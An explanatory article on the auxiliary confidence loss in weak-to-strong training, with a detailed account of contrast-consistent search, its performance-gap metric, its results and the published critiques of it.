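# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training and its roots in contrast-consistent search

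## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The auxiliary confidence loss is an objective for training a capable language model on labels written by a less capable one. It rewards the capable model for giving confident answers of its own, even when they contradict those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. A year earlier, the paper's first author, Collin Burns, had published contrast-consistent search, a method that also rewards confidence but uses no labels. The loss makes little sense outside weak-to-strong training, the experiment that Burns and colleagues built it for.

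### Why anyone would use a weak supervisor

Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate their outputs, then training the models further to reinforce the highly rated ones. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagined a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no rater could tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example as a reason to work on the problem now.

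Outputs of that size already exist. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of code. No human can read that much, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but the code was in Lean, a language whose checker can verify each logical step, and the proof passed. No such checker can determine whether a program does what its user intended or whether an answer is honest.

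People are already weaker than language models on some narrow tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. The annotators were right on 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the examples meant for training, the latter barely above chance. A language model reached about 80% when given correct labels, but scored well below that when given the annotators' labels.

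One response is to improve the supervisor, for instance by giving human raters AI assistants. This is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Researchers studying weak-to-strong training instead leave the supervisor as it is and measure how far the student can surpass it. Nobody can yet run this experiment with people supervising a broadly superhuman model, so a small model stands in for the people and a large model for the superhuman one. This substitution is also practical because the experimenters have the correct answers and can measure how well the large model did.

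### The three training runs

A pretrained model has learnt to predict text by training on an enormous corpus. Finetuning adjusts the model's weights further by training it on a much smaller set of examples from one task. The task here is usually a yes-or-no question. For example, the model might read a science question with a proposed answer and output a probability that the answer is correct. Burns and colleagues converted 22 standard language datasets to this form and balanced them so that guessing scores 50%.

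Burns and colleagues split a dataset in half and finetune a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. The weak supervisor then predicts answers for the second half, and those predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. They use separate halves because a model labelling its own training examples could repeat memorised answers, which would make its labels far more accurate than those it would give on new examples. For the same reason, they keep questions that share a passage or premise in the same half.

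Next, the experimenters finetune a large model, the strong student, on the second half, using the weak labels instead of the correct ones. This is called naive finetuning when nothing else is added to the training. In the last run, they train a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels to get the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with correct supervision. They then give all three models the same test and score the results against the correct answers.

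Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The recipe also works on modest hardware. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Anthropic's 2026 experiment used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion.

### Performance gap recovered

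The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}
$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the strong student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that reproduces its supervisor perfectly scores 0, even though naive finetuning trains it to do this. Scores below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

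PGR is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. Suppose chance in the choice of test questions shifts the student's measured accuracy by one percentage point. This changes PGR by about 0.03 if the gap is 30 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is 2 points, which is enough to turn a mediocre result into a perfect one. The measured accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling are also noisy, so a gap near zero can even change sign.

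Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They adapted PGR to a different experiment, which tried to recover correct answers from models finetuned to answer wrongly in certain contexts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). On one dataset, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 to two decimal places, and the PGRs ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. On another, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, the PGRs for the same methods ranged from 0.09 to 0.92.

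Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROC values across datasets before computing PGR, because a plain average of PGRs would have reflected little except their worst dataset. Burns and colleagues reported medians for their language tasks. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all three models scored above 0.999, and Anthropic chose its pair of models partly because there was a substantial gap between them. These precautions are reasonable, but it is safest to check the three accuracies behind any PGR before trusting it.

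A stable PGR can still make a method look better than it is, because PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor. The strong model might have done as well without weak labels. On chess puzzles, some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without finetuning. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure, the "outperforming ratio", to address a related problem. Training the weak supervisor takes some correct labels, which could instead be used to train the strong model directly. The ratio compares these two options, and a value below 1 means that training the strong model directly would have given better results with less work.

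### Soft labels, hard labels and cross-entropy

A weak supervisor's prediction can serve as a soft or hard label. A soft label keeps the predicted probability, such as 0.8 for "correct". A hard label is 1 or 0, depending on whether that probability exceeds a threshold. Applying a threshold to any model's output in the same way gives a hardened prediction. Burns and colleagues trained their students on soft labels in the language tasks, so the training data included the supervisor's uncertainty.

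Training needs a number that says how far the student's prediction is from the label, and the standard choice is binary cross-entropy. With $p$ for the student's probability of "correct" and $y$ for the label,

$$
\text{CE}(p, y) = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]
$$

If a soft label is 0.8 and the student predicts 0.6, the loss is −[0.8 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4], or about 0.59. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when the student also predicts 0.8. The minimum is above zero because the label assigns some probability to both classes. With a hard label of 1, the loss at 0.6 is about 0.51 and keeps falling toward zero as the student's prediction approaches 1.

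Now suppose that the proposed answer is wrong, and the student, which is the better model, gives it a probability of only 0.1. The student's loss against the supervisor's soft label of 0.8 is about 1.86, more than three times its loss when it gave the answer a probability of 0.6. Naive finetuning therefore penalizes the student most when it confidently and correctly disagrees with its supervisor. The auxiliary confidence loss is meant to reduce this penalty.

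### Activations and linear probes

Finetuning changes a model. A linear probe reads one without changing it. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which encode what the network has computed so far. A probe takes the activations $h$ from one layer and computes

$$
p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)
$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learnt, usually by cross-entropy against labels, while the network stays frozen. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe of this kind without the labels.

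A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how plainly the network already represents the answer. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Much of the relevant information in the final layer, but not all of it, was therefore accessible to a linear probe. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, which shows that finetuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract.

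### The task or the supervisor's errors

A student trained on flawed labels can learn the task the supervisor was attempting, or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this choice two years before the weak-to-strong experiments. In its example, an AI guards a diamond, and people train an attached "reporter" to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. The reporter could be a direct translator, which answers from the AI's own understanding of events, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would conclude. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters fit the data equally well. A single labelling mistake makes the simulator fit better, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not.

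In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong students outperformed their weak supervisors in nearly every setting, although the weak labels contained thousands of mistakes, which one might expect the students to learn to imitate. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited training data, naive finetuning should lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.

Part of the reason is statistical, and depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. If a supervisor gets 20% of its labels wrong purely at random, a student that can recognise correct answers but cannot tell which labels are bad fits the labels best by giving a probability of 0.8 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every incorrect one. Rounding those probabilities gives 100% accuracy, from labels that were only 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues simulated roughly this case and saw large gains over the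 supervisor. The gains mostly vanished when they built a supervisor whose predictions the student could easily reproduce. A real small model falls somewhere between these two cases, because its mistakes have patterns that a student can learn from enough examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of weakly labelled examples works best, and cites studies of real language models in which adding more examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

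The other proposed reason is salience, meaning how easily a pretrained model can be brought to express a concept it already represents. If "this answer is correct" is a salient concept, a few thousand roughly accurate labels may be enough to identify it, and the student will learn to use it before it learns the more complicated rule of predicting the small model's labels. EleutherAI gives a Bayesian version of this idea, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the real task.

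Wen and colleagues tested a case where the concept to be learned was not salient to the model. They built a dataset of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, then applied a method that finetunes a model on labels it generates for itself. The method did no better than chance. Any language model can spot the word "sun", but nothing in its notion of a good poem suggests that the poem should mention the sun, so it could not guess the preference without outside labels.

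Salience is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to pin down. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of it among their open questions, and unless someone measures it separately, for example with a probe, we may end up calling a concept salient merely because the student learnt it. The most salient concept is also not always the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave a model political statements and asked which were factually correct. Most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning. Those methods either used no labels or trained on easier tasks, so the result does not carry over directly to students trained on weak labels for the task itself, but it does show that a method can pick out a different concept instead of truth.

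The supervisor's errors might be salient to the strong model too. Burns and colleagues worried that their set-up could understate this problem, because their large models had not been pretrained to imitate small ones. Human writing contains many misconceptions, so for a future model trained on it, what a person would say may be as salient as the truth. If so, imitation will be harder to avoid with human supervisors than it is in experiments with small models as supervisors.

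## Consistency and confidence in contrast-consistent search

A model trained without a supervisor can't learn to copy a supervisor's mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features inside a language model were likely to have this property, so a probe that satisfied it had a good chance of tracking truth.

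### From questions to a probe

The experimenter writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. One of them is correct, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which. For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative".

The language model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each. These activations, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that detected only the final word would be perfectly consistent and perfectly useless, because it would give the same answer to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract them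 from each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts:

$$
\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-
$$

Both groups are now centred on zero, so the final word no longer splits them into two clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

This subtraction relies on the correct answer being "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If it were "Yes" for every question, the statements ending in "Yes" would be exactly the true ones, and removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" would also remove the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but someone with unlabelled questions may not know whether they are balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an imbalance in the training questions can stop the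 method from working.

The last ingredient is the linear probe, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, with weights $\theta$ and offset $b$.

### Why the objective needs both terms

Across $n$ contrast pairs, the probe minimises

$$
L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)
$$

The squared bracket is the CCS consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The squared minimum is the CCS confidence term, which pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Some possible outputs for a single pair show how they interact:

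| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on the consistency term alone could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and one trained on the confidence term alone could do so by outputting 0 for every statement. The sum of the two terms penalises both shortcuts and reaches zero only when the probe gives one statement in a pair 1 and the other 0.

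A probe that outputs the same constant $k$ for every text has a loss of $(2k-1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1$, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at $k = 0.4$. Fabien Roger (2023) used this value as a baseline in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is worse than the best constant probe. They often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Their accuracy was still high because they usually gave the correct half the higher probability.

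### Turning probabilities into answers

To answer a question, CCS averages the evidence from the two halves of the pair:

$$
\tilde p(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]
$$

For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as one answer and anything below as the other.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is greater than $p(x^-)$. Since $\sigma$ always increases with its input, that happens exactly when

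$$
\theta \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\big) > 0
$$

The offset $b$ cancels out, and the answer depends only on the difference between the two sets of activations. Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. They trained probes on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, but the encoder probe was 52.3% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

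The objective also fails to determine which answer means "Yes". A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss, 0.01, as one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups perfectly without identifying which group is which. (The auxiliary confidence loss avoids this problem because it keeps the weak labels.) To evaluate CCS, Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the correct answers in the test set and kept the better one.

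This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that no probe can score below 50%. It also raises the expected score of a worthless probe. When Roger applied the same rule to untrained probes with random weights, they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. CCS did better, but random probes are a fairer baseline than coin-flipping.

Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group the probe assigns this combined claim to is therefore the "false" group. This requires a model that can evaluate "and". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions of this kind to make CCS fully unsupervised.

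### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and several kinds of question answering. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They ran CCS ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

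They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, comparing the probabilities it gives to the two answers, and shifting the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. They also trained a probe with correct labels as a ceiling. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, including those of principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler unsupervised method discussed below.

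| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast pairs | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The main result is that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. These means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. More than half of the four-point advantage comes from T5, and without T5 the average advantage is just under two points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, against 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

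Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would keep working when a model's outputs were false. To test this, they tried to induce false outputs by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

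This is encouraging, but the test is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, was substantially misled. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy went up, and on DeBERTa the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS more than that of zero-shot prompting. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have lost accuracy because of the strange format rather than because it imitated the falsehoods. The robustness of CCS also depended on where they attached the probe. On UnifiedQA's encoder, CCS was unaffected, but on its decoder, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

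A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks, gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill, and put the candidate answer in the middle of the text. This made the outputs at the final token unlikely to reflect the review's sentiment. CCS got 93.7% right, compared with 71.6% for an adapted zero-shot method.

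Results on GPT-style models, which predict text one token at a time, were less reliable. When Roger added a short remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer, although a probe trained with labels did not. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier. The last layer mainly needs information about the next token, and after a distracting remark, the truth of the previous sentence may no longer be prominent there.

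### How much the two terms contribute

In the table, CCS is only about one point more accurate on average than PCA, which finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$ and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on. PCA's objective includes nothing about negation or probability, yet it averaged 70.1%. A clustering method applied to the same differences averaged 70.2%. The paper estimates that the standard error of such averages is at most about 0.8 points, so the one-point advantage is weak evidence that CCS is better.

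Scott Emmons argued from these numbers that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. After the pairs are built and the means subtracted, the main remaining difference between the two halves is that one is true and the other false, and almost any standard method will find it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) largely agreed after their own experiments, reported in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PCA and simple clustering performed well and varied less between runs than CCS did. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This is weaker evidence, since even unrelated methods will agree more than chance if the same questions are hard for both.

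Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS objective with one that rewards a direction that separates the two halves of each pair and penalises one along which the pairs' midpoints lie far from zero. With one weighting of these goals, the probes pointed in roughly the same direction as CCS probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score close to 0. Separate runs of CCS had a similarity of only 0.78 with each other. With a different weighting, the new objective averaged 75.6% accuracy across four sets of activations, against 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose the weighting, so their method was not fully unsupervised, but the result supports their conclusion that the paired data matter more than the exact objective. On GPT-Neo, CCS scored 55.1%, slightly below the 56.0% of random probes.

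It would be too quick to conclude that consistency and confidence are irrelevant, because PCA rewards something very similar. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this with a short calculation. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction of means, so

$$
\text{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}
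$$

The confidence part is large when texts lie far from zero in either direction, and the consistency part is large when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. PCA maximises the sum of the two parts, so like CCS it favours a direction that is confident and consistent, though in a looser sense.

The most direct measurement of how much consistency and confidence each contribute comes from VINC-S, a follow-up method from EleutherAI that gives each its own weight and can add other terms, such as a reward for treating paraphrases alike. Using the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions in truthful contexts, then tested them on harder questions in untruthful ones. With equal weights on consistency and confidence, as in PCA, the average AUROC across all layers was 0.611. The best settings reached 0.648, and all of them included confidence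 and left out consistency. EleutherAI describes these effects as small, and at the layer it considered most suitable for probing, nearly any setting worked as long as it included confidence.

### Any feature can satisfy the objective

Farquhar and colleagues had a more basic objection, which would apply even if CCS had beaten every alternative. Their theorem concerns arbitrary yes-or-no features of a question. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

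$$
p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)
$$

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its averaged answer equals $h(q)$. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. Negation consistency therefore cannot distinguish truth from the parity of a letter count.

A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is a new probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe outputs $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ instead of $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$.

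For this second proof, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct an asymmetry in the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not those near 1. This asymmetry is also why the best constant output is 0.4 and 0.6 is not equally good. For example, flipping outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02. The corrected term uses the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, so both pairs have a total loss of 0.02.

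### Probes that found something else

Theorems about possible probes do not establish which probe training will produce, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes would learn a feature unrelated to sentiment. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. They then trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla's activations, varying only the probes' random starting weights. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to about 50%. Many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy, and PCA and clustering mostly did the same.

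This is puzzling because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same random word, which should cancel out of the difference. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model may have separate directions for combinations of features, for instance "either the answer is positive or the last word is Banana, but not both". That combination differs between the two halves of a pair. Subtracting the means doesn't remove it, because across the whole dataset it is present in half of the "positive" texts and absent from the other half.

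In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's stated view instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model finetuned to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs and could instead have detected whether the word in the opinion matched the word in the answer.

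They tried to rule out such shortcuts with a version in which Alice's opinion was only implied. Examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering were mostly right, so the different objectives did not always behave alike.

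The last experiment had no distractions and varied only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the model was told to give literal, carefully researched answers than when it was simply asked whether an answer was true. If a probe had detected the model's knowledge independently of the prompt, these instructions should have made little difference.

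Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on newer models and found the same problems, though often in milder form. With random words added to film reviews, CCS on Mistral-7B scored 53%, against 94% for a probe trained with labels, so the model's activations still encoded the sentiment. In the test with Alice's explicit opinion, CCS averaged 56%, but only a few of the Mistral probes had learnt Alice's view. The researchers could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of their three models.

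To remove the combined feature described above, they also proposed grouping similar pairs and subtracting means within each group instead of across the whole dataset. To group the pairs, they average the activations of each pair's two halves, which should hide which half is true but preserve distractions such as the random word. CCS then reached 77% in both the random-word and the explicit-opinion tests, but it remained as sensitive as before to instructions about careful research.

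### Whether truth is salient enough

Defenders of CCS can accept the theorem and still expect the method to work. Farquhar and colleagues note that their proofs do not show that training will find these arbitrary probes, or even that a linear probe can express them. To compete with truth, a feature must be represented prominently along some direction in the activations. We have no reason to think that a language model represents the parity of a question's letter count this way. Truth, or something close to it, is a much better candidate. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes worked when trained on a single contrast pair, and that a probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across all the datasets, as good as training on each one separately.

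One of the CCS authors made a similar argument in reply to Roger, some months before the theorem appeared. Roger had trained 20 probes, each at right angles to all those before it, and found that their accuracy barely declined. He concluded that there were many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which, if any, corresponded to the model's beliefs. The CCS author answered that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will divide them, so the 20 probes might all be making the same distinction. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false statement, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to chance, which fits this reading.

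This explains well why CCS works on ordinary datasets. It also leaves the critics' main point standing, because the success now depends on how a particular model represents a particular set of questions, and the objective cannot guarantee that truth will be the most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues expect truth to become harder to pick out from other features. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth. Political leaning was one such competing feature in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, which included CCS.

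## How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Contrast-consistent search rewards confidence but has no labels to indicate which question its probe should answer. The auxiliary confidence loss keeps the weak supervisor's labels, which roughly indicate the task, and adds the strong student's own answers as a second set of labels. The student's answers have zero weight at the start of training and later have up to three times the weight of the supervisor's labels.

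### The formula

For each question $x$, Burns and colleagues train the student to minimise

$$
L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)
$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the proposed answer is correct, $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's soft label, and CE is the binary cross-entropy from the first section. The hardened prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is greater than a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives naive finetuning, and setting it to 1 would give pure self-training, in which the student learns only from its own answers.

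The earlier example of a correct disagreement had a soft label of 0.8 and a student prediction of 0.1, which gave a loss of about 1.86 under naive finetuning. The student's hardened prediction is 0, which is close to 0.1, so the second term is small. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the total loss is about 0.54.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms can be merged into one:

$$
L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)
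$$

In this form, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with an edited label. The mixed target in the example is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so the student trains as if the supervisor had rejected the answer.

Before weak-to-strong training, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) used mixed targets of this kind for images with unreliable labels, in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. One task was to detect people in photographs where annotators had left some people unmarked. As in naive finetuning, ordinary cross-entropy penalises a network for correctly disagreeing with its labels, in this case by finding a person the annotators missed. Mixing in the network's own hardened predictions raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 30.9% to 44.6%. Reed and colleagues also warned that a network that gives its labels too little weight could become a "delusional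 agent". On handwritten digits, they got the best results by giving the network's own prediction a weight of only 0.2.

### The threshold

Burns and colleagues choose the threshold $t$ for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions exceed it, rather than using the obvious value of 0.5. Each batch has 32 examples, so the 16 highest predictions become 1 and the other 16 become 0.

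Suppose the student's predictions in one batch early in training range from 0.55 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 would turn them all into 1, and the loss would train the student to call every answer correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe this danger in image classification in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*. When most labels are wrong and training relies mainly on the network's own predictions, the network can reduce its loss by putting every image in the same class. They added a penalty for uneven use of the classes. The auxiliary confidence loss instead sets the threshold so that half the batch falls above it, which prevents the hardened predictions from all being the same.

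The drawback is that a hardened prediction can contradict the student's original prediction. A prediction of 0.6 in that batch would probably fall in the lower half and become 0, even though the student assigned the answer a better than even chance of being correct. The student's "own answer" therefore depends on how its prediction ranks against its predictions for the other questions in the batch.

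Setting the threshold to split each batch in half makes sense because Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but individual batches can still be unbalanced. A random batch of 32 has exactly 16 correct answers only about 14% of the time. Even if a student ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, the threshold would put about two examples per batch on the wrong side, on average, and these would be the ones nearest to it.

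Burns and colleagues found that the balancing made little or no difference for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings. For unbalanced data, which causes further problems, they recommend working out the split from the weak supervisor's predictions. Their released code does this for each batch. If the weak labels average 0.3, it turns roughly the top 30% of the student's predictions into 1. EleutherAI's training code, which processed one example at a time, used the median of the student's last 32 predictions instead.

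### The weight and its schedule

The weight $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, then stays there. Burns and colleagues used a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The weight on the confidence loss starts at zero because rewarding confidence in the model's first predictions would reinforce noise. To turn a language model into a classifier, Burns and colleagues replace its output layer with a new two-output layer, initialised with the model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Before finetuning, the model has not learned that "1" means "correct", so its predictions carry little information about the task. In their released code, the new layer's weights instead all start at zero, so every initial prediction is exactly 0.5.

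Work on noisy image labels supports a gradual start. Reed and colleagues began with a network they had already trained in the ordinary way, and suggested that future work might vary the weight over time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning*, tested Reed's method with 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The method performed well only at certain fixed weights. The network's own predictions needed enough weight to resist the bad labels, but too much would stop the network from learning the basic pattern at the start of training. Increasing the weight during training is one way to meet both requirements.

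The released code schedules the auxiliary loss's weight differently from the paper. By default, the maximum weight is 0.5 and the warm-up lasts for the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, the code multiplies the maximum by the fraction of all training completed, not the fraction of the warm-up completed. With these defaults, the weight therefore rises to only 0.05 by the end of the warm-up and then jumps to 0.5, instead of increasing gradually to the maximum. Burns and colleagues warn that the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings.

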